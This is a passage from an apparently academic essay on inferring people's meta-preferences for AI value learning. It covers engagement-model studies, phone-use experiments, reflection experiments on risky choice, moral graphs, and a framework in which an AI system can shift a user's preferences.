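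This method can work even if participants misreport their feelings, as long as they do so in the same way when they choose and when the computer chooses. If everyone overstates pride by a third, the estimated weight on pride shrinks to compensate. Bernheim and colleagues checked part of this assumption by estimating the weights from the games that people could skip. Those weights predicted choices in the other games almost perfectly. Ratings given before a choice also matched ratings given after it.

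The smoker would be a much harder test, because this method assumes the same a and b in both states, and that assumption failed for her ratings. Weights estimated from her choices while she craves may also differ from her weights on a day without craving. The method further assumes that people ultimately care only about their own mental states. If she wants to be rid of the craving because she thinks dependence is beneath her, the method counts that wish only to the extent that she feels something about it.

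In a separate survey, Bernheim and colleagues asked about schemes to help people with self-control, such as larger penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early. People expected to feel better and benefit more if they could volunteer for such a scheme than if somebody imposed it on them. Ji adds that even if people's reports let us know exactly how they rank outcomes and acts of choosing, a policy would still depend on the policymaker's own preferences about which preferences people should have.

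### One signal to trust

Online platforms have extensive records of what people do but few of what they say they want. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) worked with Twitter on notifications that recommend a tweet. People can click on these, reply, share or watch a video, and any of these actions may show interest, irritation or boredom. They can also press "See less often". Milli and colleagues treat this button as an anchor, a signal whose meaning they assume, and take pressing it to mean that the person did not value the notification.

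As a rough example of how the anchor works, suppose people value half of their notifications. They press "See less often" on 2% of all notifications but never on ones they value, so they press it on 4% of the ones they don't value. Suppose they also press it on 0.4% of the notifications they reply to. If replying doesn't itself affect the chance of pressing, then a tenth of the notifications they reply to are unwanted, since 0.4 is a tenth of 4, and they value the other 90%.

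Milli and colleagues first tried the model with no links between the behaviours, and almost every estimate came out negative. People often click on a tweet to find out what it is before they decide that they want fewer like it. With the same numbers, if they press the button on 5% of the notifications they click on, the model implies that 125% of those are unwanted. When Milli and colleagues let the chance of pressing depend on whether the person had clicked or opened the notification, the estimates became sensible. Fitted to three days of data from millions of users, the model gave a 65% chance that a person valued a notification she had clicked on and a 93% chance for one she had replied to.

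Milli and colleagues prove that they can identify the probability that a user values something, given any combination of behaviours, under three assumptions. The anchor must carry information about value whatever else the user did, it must not influence her other behaviour, and once she has pressed it, her earlier clicks must add no information about value. The proof also needs inputs that the clicks don't supply, so they set the overall share of valued notifications at a half and assumed that nobody valued any of the notifications Twitter sent at random. They judged the result by whether it ranked behaviours plausibly, and didn't compare it with surveys of what users valued.

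The choice of anchor matters. Milli and colleagues point out that some people mark a tweet as a favourite to bookmark it or to end a conversation politely, so a favourite is a less clear signal than it seems. They argue that a platform with no good channel for explicit feedback can't measure value.

The "See less often" button is relevant to meta-preferences because pressing it is a request about what one will see later. But a woman who can't resist celebrity gossip, and wishes she could, may click on every item and never think of pressing the button. The model would infer that she values gossip. Its anchor, the button, shows what some users disown, and the model assumes that other behaviour means the same thing for them as for users who never disown anything.

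### Wanting ten and watching fourteen

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user who can't stop scrolling. They compare the platform to a host who sees that his guests have emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, when some of them hoped he would take it away. Like Peysakhovich's dieter, the user has an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2. After each item, system 1 may move her straight to the next. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to visit, and it foresees what system 1 will do.

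After each item, a user wants another with probability q, so she wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once she has had enough, system 1 still makes her watch another with probability p each time, which adds an average of p/(1 − p) items. Suppose an item she wants is worth 1.5 to her, an item she doesn't want is worth nothing, and watching either takes time worth 1. If q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, she wants ten items on average, for a gain of 10 × 0.5 = 5, and watches four more, for a loss of 4. Her net gain from the fourteen items is 1. Another user, who wants fourteen items on average and stops when she has had them, gains 7. The platform records an average of fourteen items for both users.

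Sessions get longer as a platform increases p, until p reaches 5/6. At that point the user watches fifteen items and gains nothing, and if p rises further she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the value that maximises time spent always leaves the user with a gain of 0. They assume throughout that the platform wants its users to be happy and measures this by the time they spend.

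Asking the two users how many items they wanted would distinguish them. If the first says she wanted ten, then p/(1 − p) is 4 and p is 0.8. We could not learn this from her sessions, however many we watched. The inference holds only if system 2 answers the question and she can remember or predict how much she wanted.

Kleinberg and colleagues also consider asking users after each session how satisfied they are, but the answers are easy to misread. For the first user, satisfaction falls as sessions lengthen to about nine items, then rises, because she usually has a very long session when she wanted a lot. A platform that looked only at long sessions would conclude that longer sessions are better, although on average four of her fourteen items are unwanted. The platform also shouldn't aim only to minimise unwanted use, since someone who never visits has none.

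Like Peysakhovich's model, this one treats system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences, so it can't represent someone who likes being carried along by a stream of videos and thinks her planning self is too strict.

### Ideal and actual phone use

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) compares what people say about their phone use with what they do. The study recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They also reported whether they had used their phones too much in the past three weeks and, if so, by what percentage they would ideally have cut their use. More than half thought they used their phones too much. About 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, and 42% wanted no change.

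Allcott and colleagues then gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which in most cases they couldn't override immediately. Nobody paid them to use it, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the last weeks of the study. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three more weeks with the tool.

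Another random group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, so using the apps seems to be partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues put these results into a model in which self-control problems feed habits, and estimate that without such problems people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less a day.

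The stated wishes and the behaviour agree fairly well. People who said they wanted to cut down valued the limits more, and the limits had a larger effect on them. This is stronger evidence than the gym contracts gave, where Carrera and colleagues found little connection between buying a contract and other signs of a self-control problem. Allcott and colleagues add that their participants used the limits repeatedly over 12 weeks, whereas gym-goers decided only once about an unfamiliar contract. But part of the agreement came from the surveys, which walked participants through setting limits to match the ideal use they had just reported. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool alone would have had less effect.

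It is also unclear how far to trust the people who wanted no change. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief using the same data, reports that self-control problems add at least ten minutes a day for 78% of participants. That group must include many who had said that their phone use was about right. The question was about the whole phone and the estimate covers only six apps, but some of these people may still have underestimated the problem. Participants who were neither paid nor given limits also underestimated their own future use by about 4% in survey after survey, even after a reminder of how much they had used the apps before.

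People who cut their phone use because of the payments scored slightly better on an overall index of well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Allcott and colleagues found no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. So either people who want to use their phones less are wrong about what it would do for them, or a few weeks is too short for the benefit to appear, or they want it for reasons other than feeling better. Only in the last case would their wish resemble a standing value like m. The brief puts the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, but this figure comes from the economic model, not from people's reports of how they felt. According to the brief, the participants were adults with an average age of 34, and short videos have spread widely since 2020.

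### Reporting a wish one thinks one ought to have

Reports about one's own desires are subject to the usual errors, and people may also simply give the respectable answer. Exercise, saving for retirement, unhealthy eating, social media and smartphones topped the list of activities that participants said they did too much or too little, and there is a clear public consensus on all five. People who had never examined their own wishes would produce much the same list by repeating that consensus. So it matters that some participants also gave up money for the limits.

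A researcher can test for the desire for approval by changing the audience. If the smoker tells her doctor that she longs to be rid of the craving but writes on an anonymous form that she doesn't much mind it, she probably wants the doctor's approval. This test would miss someone who also gives herself the respectable answer. She may believe that a sensible person in her position would want to be free of the craving, and report that belief as her own wish.

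Turning down an expensive offer doesn't show whether a person's wish is weak or missing. John wants cigarettes more than he wishes not to want them, so he would turn down a $50 pill that removed the desire. So would a man who only thinks he ought to have John's wish. A better test would let them act on the wish while giving up almost nothing. Suppose they can choose between two brands of cigarette that they enjoy equally, one of which is less habit-forming. John will take the less habit-forming one. The other man may take it too, because he thinks he should. If he does so year after year with nobody watching, it is hard to say what is missing from his wish that John's has.

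Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite work by Treiman and colleagues finding that annotators, the people whose judgements train AI systems, often adjust their answers when they believe the answers will shape a system. Some override their own judgement to give the system norms they would like it to have. This distorts the data for a learner trying to infer what annotators themselves would choose, but it may be the best evidence of meta-preferences in the data. A smoker who marks the answer without the cigarette as better, because she doesn't want the machine to learn her taste for smoking, is doing on a small scale what Steiner describes in his third reading of wanting to quit. To use this evidence, the learner would have to know which annotators were answering in this way, and their answers alone wouldn't show it.

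### Teaching people how to answer

If the reporting model is the problem, one could try to make people follow it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with judgements of short clips from a driving game. In one example, the car loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. People could sensibly compare clips by the points scored or by how far the driver fell short of the best possible driving, and the two methods can give opposite answers. A clip in which the car wanders about collecting coins may score more points, but fall further short of the best possible driving, than one in which it drives straight towards a goal it hasn't reached yet.

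The researchers tried to steer people towards one rule or the other in three ways. Showing them the relevant quantity for each clip and training them in the rule beforehand both worked well. Rewording the question helped only in some cases. When participants had to learn a rule in one game and apply it in another, their answers no longer followed either rule, and the researchers suspect the task had tired them out.

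The weak point of the smoker's ratings is that we don't know a₀ and b₀. We could train her to use the scale in a fixed way, with practice on both craving days and craving-free days. But we couldn't check her answers against known rewards, as the researchers could in the driving game, where the rules set the rewards. If her ratings become more regular after training, she may have learned to report her days on a common scale, or she may have learned what ratings the researcher expects, and the ratings would look the same either way.

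Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how people express a reward function, not the function itself. That is harder with a question such as "How much would you value being free of the craving, whatever you then did?", because the smoker may never have thought about freedom from craving as separate from not smoking.

### Inferring one value from another

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes that an AI system should infer people's values from their other values as well as from what they do. He has never met the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, but he is confident that this cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom. The reason is that the cousin presumably values his health, and a scorpion threatens it. People want many things because they expect them to bring about others. On this view, a thing's value is its value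 for its own sake plus the difference the person believes it makes to everything else she values.

Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A standard IRL system might conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding to her, but it couldn't infer that she wants to avoid flu, because a reward function represents how much she values each thing and not why. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the system also represent her beliefs about causes. If she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 20% to 5%, and not having flu is worth 100 to her, the vaccination is worth 15.

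The same calculation could help to separate the reasons behind a meta-preference. Suppose the smoker would give up 10 for a treatment that ended her craving for good. She says she expects it to lower her risk of lung disease from 15% to 5%, and that avoiding the disease is worth 80 to her. The lower risk then accounts for 8 of the 10, which leaves at most 2 for being free of the craving for its own sake. Choices alone would not distinguish her from a woman who also offers 10 but thinks the treatment can't help her lungs, and who would seem to mind the craving itself much more.

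Anything the first woman leaves off the list, such as the money she would save or how pleased her mother would be, stays in the remainder and counts as dislike of the craving. She also has to give all her numbers on one scale, which brings back the problem of the reporting model, and she has to know her own beliefs about causes well enough to state them. De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula but no experiment. His method seems most useful for wishes that serve some further end, such as not having a scorpion in the bedroom, and least useful for a wish that serves none, which is what m was meant to capture.

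He also leaves open what a system should do when a value rests on a false belief. His example is someone who values smoking only because they think it hardly affects their health. If we ask this person whether they would like to be free of their craving, they may truthfully say no. That answer fits their purchases, and neither the answer nor the purchases show that they would answer differently if they knew more about how smoking affects their health.

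## What reflection adds

The obvious way to find out whether someone would answer differently if they knew more is to tell them and ask again. To collect reflection data, we show a person their own earlier choices, a conflict among them, or an argument about them, and then ask them to choose or judge again. For example, a smoker may report that she wishes she didn't crave cigarettes. If we show her that report beside a year of her receipts, she has to decide what to do about the mismatch, even if she chooses to ignore it. Her response gives us information that neither the report nor the receipts contain.

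### What a revision shows

Suppose the smoker holds the principle that a craving shouldn't decide what she does. Let p be how much the principle matters to her and s how much she wants tomorrow's cigarettes, both at the moment we ask. We show her the principle, in her own words, next to her cigarette receipts. If she gives tomorrow's packet to a friend, p is greater than s. If she retracts the principle, s is greater than p. We learn which is greater but not by how much, since with s = 2 she would give the packet away whether p was 3 or 300.

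To learn how much p exceeds s, we would have to vary what she could earn by keeping the packet. If she still hands it over when keeping it would earn her $5, but keeps it for $20, the difference is between $5 and $20. That is ordinary price evidence, but we could collect it only because the question had made the principle affect her choice.

She may also keep the principle and leave the packet where it is. This doesn't show that p equals s, because she may be tired, not see the conflict, or think smoking is an exception to the principle.

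Reflection leads to a revision only when there is a conflict to resolve, which limits what it can tell us about w, the weight the smoker gives to her rewards in the other state. Several accounts of her, with different values of w and m, predicted the same prices for the pill. Each account is consistent, so her choices give her no conflict to resolve, and reflecting on them would not tell the accounts apart.

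Reflection can help when her two states disagree. In an earlier example she gave the other day's rewards a weight of 0.5 on craving days and 0.4 on free days, although a person with a single reward function would have weights that multiply to 1. We could show her the trades she makes on each kind of day and ask which she stands by. If she stands by the craving-day trades, the craving-day weight w stays at 0.5 and the free-day weight has to rise to 2. If she stands by the free-day trades, the free-day weight stays at 0.4 and w has to rise to 2.5. Her answer shows which day's judgement overrules the other, whatever scale we use for the rewards of a free day, but it doesn't determine that scale.

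### Choosing rules and then breaking them

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran the most direct experiment of this kind, using gambles instead of cigarettes. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first chose which rules they wanted to make decisions for them. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chose gamble A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Participants who declined a rule made the decision themselves. Coloured circles stood for the gambles, so participants judged each rule in general. Every rule also had an opposite, such as one that gave C over A. About 85% of participants chose each sensible rule, and about 10% chose each opposite.

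They then made 33 choices among gambles, many of which earlier researchers had used to get people to break such rules. Those who had chosen a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who hadn't broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Their choices among gambles alone would therefore not have shown who wanted to follow the rule, just as drug use alone doesn't show whether someone is Frankfurt's unwilling addict or his willing one.

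Finally, participants saw each conflict on a screen. In one example, a person chooses from three gambles: a 20% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. She takes the $10 gamble, but switches to the $6 one when the $7 one is removed. The $7 gamble has the same odds as the $10 one and a smaller prize, so it probably made the $10 gamble look good. But she had also chosen the rule that removing an option she doesn't want should not change her choice. She could now take the $10 gamble both times, take the $6 gamble both times, drop the rule, or leave everything as it was. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that people resolved in each way.

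| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchosen options don't matter | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Same choice when the same pair returns | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Swapping a part common to both gambles doesn't matter | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Mixing both gambles with a third doesn't matter (independence) | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
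| Take the gamble with better chances at every prize (dominance) | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All six rules | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20 | 35 | 33 |

In the few remaining cases, people changed their gambles and either still broke the rule or dropped it too. When people made their choices and rules agree by changing only one of them, they kept the rule and changed their choices 79% of the time for the sensible rule and 36% of the time for its opposite. The 36% figure roughly measures how readily people go along with any rule they have once ticked.

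So participants usually changed their choice to fit the rule. But the experiment gives little evidence of how strongly they held the rules, because the preferences they gave up were weak. The $10 gamble is worth $2 on average and the $6 gamble $2.40, so someone who switches in either direction to satisfy the rule gives up very little. One participant remarked that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make. A smoker's desire for a cigarette is usually stronger than these preferences.

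Tiredness probably explains some of the conflicts that people left unresolved. They left 31% unresolved the first time a rule came up and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, so that people chose more rules and met more conflicts, the increase was larger, from 33% to 65%.

### People who stand by their choices

Older evidence points the other way. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against choices that broke the independence rule or a closely related one, and few changed their minds. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, point out that the study had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices, but two recent studies by Humphrey and Kruse with larger samples reached the same conclusion.

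Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data to see why the findings differ. They gave each participant equal weight, however many conflicts that person had, and analysed each rule separately. People revised towards the rule significantly more often than towards its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and the rule about unchosen options. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study of 500 people, which covered only independence, also shows no tendency to revise towards the rule. Participants changed their gambles to fit it in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31%.

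Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about unchosen options on 451 new participants. People revised 21% of their violations to fit the rule and 7% to fit its opposite. The difference is clear, but both rates are far below the 78% in the table. Oddly, 51% of these participants had initially chosen the opposite rule, compared with 78% for the rule itself. Many of them were probably choosing without much thought.

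Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who break independence reject it, and also that rules about mixtures of gambles are so complex that people don't notice breaking them. These explanations compete, since a person can't stand by a violation she hasn't noticed. For dominance, the second seems much more likely. Dominance was the most popular rule, yet 85% of those who chose it broke it at least once, and people left half of the conflicts between the rule and their choices unresolved. Few of them can have wanted worse odds of winning. The comparison with the opposite rule is weak evidence because it rests on only 16 conflicts.

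The evidence on independence is harder to interpret. Online participants who scored below average on a test of reflective reasoning changed their gambles to fit the rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their gambles in 27% of cases and dropped the rule in 30%. If careful thought simply led people to side with the rule, the better reasoners should have done so more often. People who sided with the rule also clicked sooner, after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 for those who dropped it. They may have held the rule firmly, or they may have deferred to it.

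Herweg and colleagues redesigned the experiment to give people reasons to break the rules. They left out the silly opposites, whose presence may have made the sensible rules look better than they were. Participants reviewed all their choices under a rule together, including those that agreed with it. The researchers also showed them what each gamble would pay on every draw of a number from 1 to 100. In one pair, the better gamble pays €30 on 20 numbers, €9 on 42 and nothing on 38, while the worse one pays €30 on 20, €9 on 38 and nothing on 42. But on the 20 numbers where the worse gamble pays €30, the better one pays nothing. Someone who expects to regret missing €30 may knowingly take the worse gamble. When earlier researchers offered the same pair with prizes a third of the size, in pounds, 42% of people chose the worse gamble.

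Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up following and endorsing the rule, and intentional if she ends up doing neither. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could place almost half of the participants in a clear category. Of these, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one on purpose. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for transitivity, which Bayle and colleagues had found to be one of the two rules people want to keep.

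Whether people put a rule above their own choice depends on the size of the stakes, whether they understand the rule, and whether anyone has shown them a reason to break it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw the abstract rule and their own inconsistency, while Herweg's participants could also see what they might regret.

### Revising without choosing a rule

In *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*, Breig and Feldman (2024) let people revise their choices among gambles without mentioning any principle or giving them new information, and treat a revised choice as the correction of a mistake. Their *Pre-Analysis Plan for Risky Mistakes and Revisions* (2019) starts from the fact that people who face the same options several times don't always choose the same one. If this randomness comes from mistakes, people could be losing a great deal by it. Herweg and colleagues list the study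 among several in which reconsidering generally made choices more consistent with expected-utility theory.

But if somebody picks one gamble on Monday and another on Tuesday, the order alone doesn't show which she prefers. Nielsen and Rehbeck make this objection and argue that people who see the principle have strictly more information the second time. Breig and Feldman's reading is easier to defend where we know something about the first choice. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) found that people who choose quickly tend to favour an option that looks better beside a similar but worse one, like the $10 gamble above, and that many then revise their choice. With time and incentives, the effect fell to zero in one experiment and to a third of its peak in another. It remained large only when the two main options were equally good, so nobody had much reason to switch.

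In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed people a conflict between two of their own answers without stating a rule. The 596 participants, students at Cornell, chose between hypothetical plans that determined how much they could spend each year in retirement. The same choice appeared in several forms. In one version, a cautious plan offered a 50% chance of $150,000 a year, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. A bolder plan offered a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. Another version showed the same two plans as a tree, with chance events at ages 35 and 50. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session, 26% had made inconsistent choices in pairs like this.

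The researchers put the two answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. The students could then change either, both or neither. The returning students changed at least one answer in 46% of these cases. They did so in only 1.9% of the cases mixed in as a check, where the two answers already agreed. By the end of the second session, two to four weeks after the first, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%. Intransitive choices, such as taking A over B, B over C and C over A, had fallen from 38.1% to 5.3%.

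Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the random part of the students' choices shrank by 70% after reflection, and they found no systematic change in the students' aversion to risk. A learner that averaged enough of the original answers might therefore have got the typical student's attitude to risk about right, even if the students had never reflected.

One inconsistency didn't shrink at all. Some screens showed a choice at age 50 by itself. Others showed the same choice with the rest of the tree in grey, and explained that the grey parts could have happened but hadn't. Students who chose differently in the two cases kept doing so after repeated chances to reconsider. Perhaps $72,000 a year feels different to someone who can see that luck might have brought her $150,000. The one departure that survived reflection therefore concerns a counterfactual outcome, not a counterfactual preference.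 People don't seem to regard their sensitivity to what might have been as an error.

### When the prompt points one way

In the experiments so far, the people asking tried not to favour any answer, but many real prompts do favour one. For example, a doctor who asks a smoker to think again wants her to think about her lungs. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, works out what we can infer when a prompt leaves the facts and options unchanged but puts more emphasis on one of two considerations, such as health rather than pleasure. The theory takes as given how the options rank on each consideration. It assumes that the person's choices are consistent before the prompt and consistent after it, and that any reversal favours the option that ranks higher on the emphasised consideration.

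Suppose the smoker ranks a cigarette above nicotine gum and gum above a cigar. Gum is best for her health, followed by the cigarette and then the cigar. After a health prompt the cigar must still come last, because health gives her no reason to move it up. Ertemel calls such comparisons protected. Only the cigarette and the gum can change places, and the theory doesn't predict whether they will. If she switches to gum, we know that gum is better for her health. We also know that she enjoys the cigarette more, provided her first ranking never put an option below one that was both less healthy and less enjoyable.

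We can't tell from her choices how much more weight she gives to health after the prompt. Suppose the cigarette beats the gum by 3 on pleasure, the gum beats the cigarette by 2 on health, and k is the weight she gives to health relative to pleasure. She took the cigarette before the prompt, so k was below 1.5. She takes the gum afterwards, so k is now above 1.5, but it could be 1.6 or 160. Even these bounds require numerical scores for pleasure and health, which Ertemel's theory doesn't supply because it uses only rankings.

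The theory makes a stronger prediction about a series of prompts that increasingly emphasise health. Each change in her choice must improve her health at the expense of pleasure, and she can't return to an option she has abandoned. With three options, she can change at most twice. If she goes from the cigarette to the gum and back again, some assumption is false, although the test doesn't show which. Ertemel offers no data.

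He is also wise not to treat the revised choice as the better one, because a prompt about pleasure would push the choice the other way. Suppose a smoker switches to gum after hearing about her lungs, then back to cigarettes after an evening talking about enjoying life while it lasts. She may have changed only what she was attending to. We would want the same answer after prompts in both directions before concluding that one preference overrules the other.

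### Questions a value learner could ask

An AI system that learns people's values could collect reflection data on a much larger scale than any experimenter. Armstrong's main tool for this is the one-step hypothetical, a question about a situation so close to the person's own that they can answer it now, without anyone first persuading them to adopt a new outlook. "If a clinic offered you a pill for the craving today, would you take it?" is a one-step hypothetical, whereas "What would you want after ten years of philosophy?" is about a situation too far from the person's own.

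Armstrong illustrates the method with a man who prices a small violin. If we could ask him in every possible way, his answers might average about 5.5, but they might differ between morning, midday and evening, and change again when the question mentions that the violin is handmade. Whether to trust his evening self, or his fondness for handmade things, depends on his meta-preferences. In practice we could ask him only once or twice before the questions changed how he felt about the violin, and Armstrong regards any later answers as tainted. One reader objected that longer thought usually makes opinions more valid, not less. Both may be right, because the man learns something if he works out what he would do with the violin, but hearing the word "handmade" four times may just make him like the word.

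People also mispredict themselves. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, Armstrong considers someone who wants apples today, wrongly expects to want apples tomorrow, and will in fact want oranges. Asking them today what they will want tomorrow would not reveal the mistake. Armstrong takes this as a strong reason to assess preferences over time. A single question might still reveal a meta-preference that covers the case, such as wanting to be able to follow one's different tastes at different times. For the smoker, assessing preferences over time means asking both on days with cravings and on days without them, and asking each time about the other kind of day.

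Meta-preferences can also be conditional. A man may want to hold a philosophical position if someone gives him a convincing argument for it, or want to give up a cause if it leads to disaster. *Conditional meta-preferences* describes the awkward case of a person who would keep a belief against strong evidence but would want to drop it if most of his friends did. Such conditions can make a revised answer ambiguous. Suppose the smoker says she is happy to crave cigarettes, sees a scan of her lungs, and then says she would rather not. She may have changed her mind, or she may always have wanted to lose the craving if it was harming her and only now learned that it was. She would give the same two answers in either case. Asking her beforehand what she would want if the scan were bad could distinguish the two, provided she can predict her own reaction.

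Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a method in 2024 that asks people to compare values directly. A chatbot interviews each participant about a hard case, such as how an AI system should answer someone who wants advice about an abortion, and writes down what the participant thinks is worth paying attention to in that case. Participants then read short stories about somebody who moves from one such value to another, and say whether that person has become wiser. Their answers form a moral graph, in which an arrow from one value to another means that people judged the second wiser in that context. In a trial with 500 Americans, about 89% felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

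Like revisions, the arrows show a direction but not a size. If 70 out of 100 people think it wiser to listen to a frightened patient than to recite the rules to her, we know how many people agree but not how much wiser it is, so an assistant still has to decide how much of the rules to recite. People are also judging a person in a story rather than themselves. A smoker may agree that somebody who stopped caring about cigarettes would be wiser, yet not want to stop caring about them herself. To learn her own meta-preference, we would have to ask her about herself.

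### Wording and steering

Reflection data depend on how the question is asked. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, observe that people often resolve conflicts among their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, the people around them and how the issue is presented. The experiments support this. More than 80% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants chose each sensible rule, while in Herweg and colleagues' version, which used four of the same six rules, the share ranged from about 40% to over 80%.

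A learner can address this by varying the wording and order of its questions and keeping only the answers that stay the same. Benjamin and colleagues shuffled which of the two answers came first, and Slovic and Tversky gave arguments on both sides. If the smoker disowns her craving after every version of the question, the direction of her meta-preference is about as well established as it can be. If she disowns it after half of them, her meta-preference is only partially identified, and the different answers show its range. Reporting this range is more useful than averaging the answers, which would imply that she half disowns the craving.

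The person asking can also steer the answer without saying anything false. Suppose the smoker prefers a cigarette to gum, gum to having neither, and having neither to a cigarette. To be consistent, she has to reverse one of these preferences. Reversing the first makes gum her top choice, reversing the second makes it neither, and reversing the third makes it the cigarette. A system that offers to reverse only the first two has ruled out cigarettes before she answers. Benjamin and colleagues avoided this by letting people rank all the options again or decline to. A system that can choose which of a person's many conflicts to raise, and when, can steer far more than a laboratory can, particularly if its owner profits from the result.

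The experimenters guarded in several ways against participants revising their answers to please them. Students revised only 1.9% of the time when their answers were already consistent, which shows that people don't change their answers merely because someone asks again. It doesn't rule out a wish to please, since a student whose answers already agree has nothing to correct. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules are a better check. Participants saw those conflicts described in the same neutral words and still changed their gambles to fit a silly rule 20% of the time. Another safeguard is that the pressure to revise came from a rule the participants had chosen themselves.

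Another check is to tell the person how the question came about. Franklin and colleagues point out that people have preferences about how their preferences form, and cite Ben Colburn's argument that unconscious influence undermines autonomy because people can't understand why they want what they want. If the smoker still disowns her craving after learning that the system chose that moment because she had just been coughing, the timing matters less. But knowing about the timing might not undo its effect on her.

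### Who decides what counts as good reflection

All of this assumes that some conditions for reflecting are better than others. Philosophers and economists who define a person's real interests by idealised preferences usually mean the preferences she would have with full information, clear reasoning, no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues object that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences come out when they are excited or moved, and there is evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Even the wish for one's principles to be consistent, on which the experiments rely, is a meta-preference. So we would already need to know a person's meta-preferences to choose the conditions for finding them out.

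Benjamin and colleagues state their own version of the assumption, that choices made closer to ideal conditions are better evidence of what matters to a person. They grant that this may be false, since getting partway to an ideal can be worse than not starting. They found that successive rounds of reconsideration didn't push choices one way and then back, which gives the assumption some support. But people can move steadily towards an answer either because it reflects what matters to them or because the questions keep leading them there.

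We could also test whether the circle does any harm in a particular case by asking the smoker, once during a calm hour and once during a craving, which of the two moods should decide about cigarettes. If she gives the same answer both times, it doesn't matter which mood we started with. The test covers only the conditions we thought to try, and someone else might say that she should decide with her family around her, or after a week in the mountains.

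The circularity does matter if the woman endorses, in each mood, the preferences she has in that mood. When she is calm, she says that nobody should trust a craving, but when she has a craving, she says that people who aren't craving have forgotten what they are giving up. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, which suggests settling the conflict by comparing strength. But that requires a common scale for the two moods, and neither her choices nor her revisions provide one.

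## What an AI system should do with the part that stays undetermined

Some accounts of the smoker differ in ways that no offer of the pill could reveal. On a scale where smoking during a craving is worth 1, a day without craving or cigarettes is worth 2 on one account and 0.5 on another. Both accounts predict that she will pay 0.5 for the pill on an ordinary day and nothing on a theatre day. Suppose an assistant controls the pills and has to make each day as good as possible for her as she lives through it. On the first account, it should give her the pill, which raises the value of her day from 1 to 2. On the second, it should withhold the pill even though she would pay for it, because taking it would lower the value of her day from 1 to 0.5.

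A system that only predicts her purchases never has to choose between these accounts, but one that acts for her has to if its rule for acting uses the missing number.

### Reward functions that the system can change

Carroll and colleagues' framework, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), gives each cognitive state θ its own reward function R_θ. Each R_θ scores all the AI system's acts, including those it takes while the person is in a different state. Bob in his natural state therefore has preferences about what the system should show him if he becomes a conspiracy theorist.

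Every day the system either does nothing, which returns Bob to his natural state, or shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next day.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's reward | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracist Bob's reward | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob thinks the system should never show him conspiracy theories, and conspiracist Bob thinks it always should. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when, as here, no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. We can recognise this ambiguity without putting the two Bobs' rewards on a common scale, because multiplying one Bob's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant, doesn't change which policy he thinks best.

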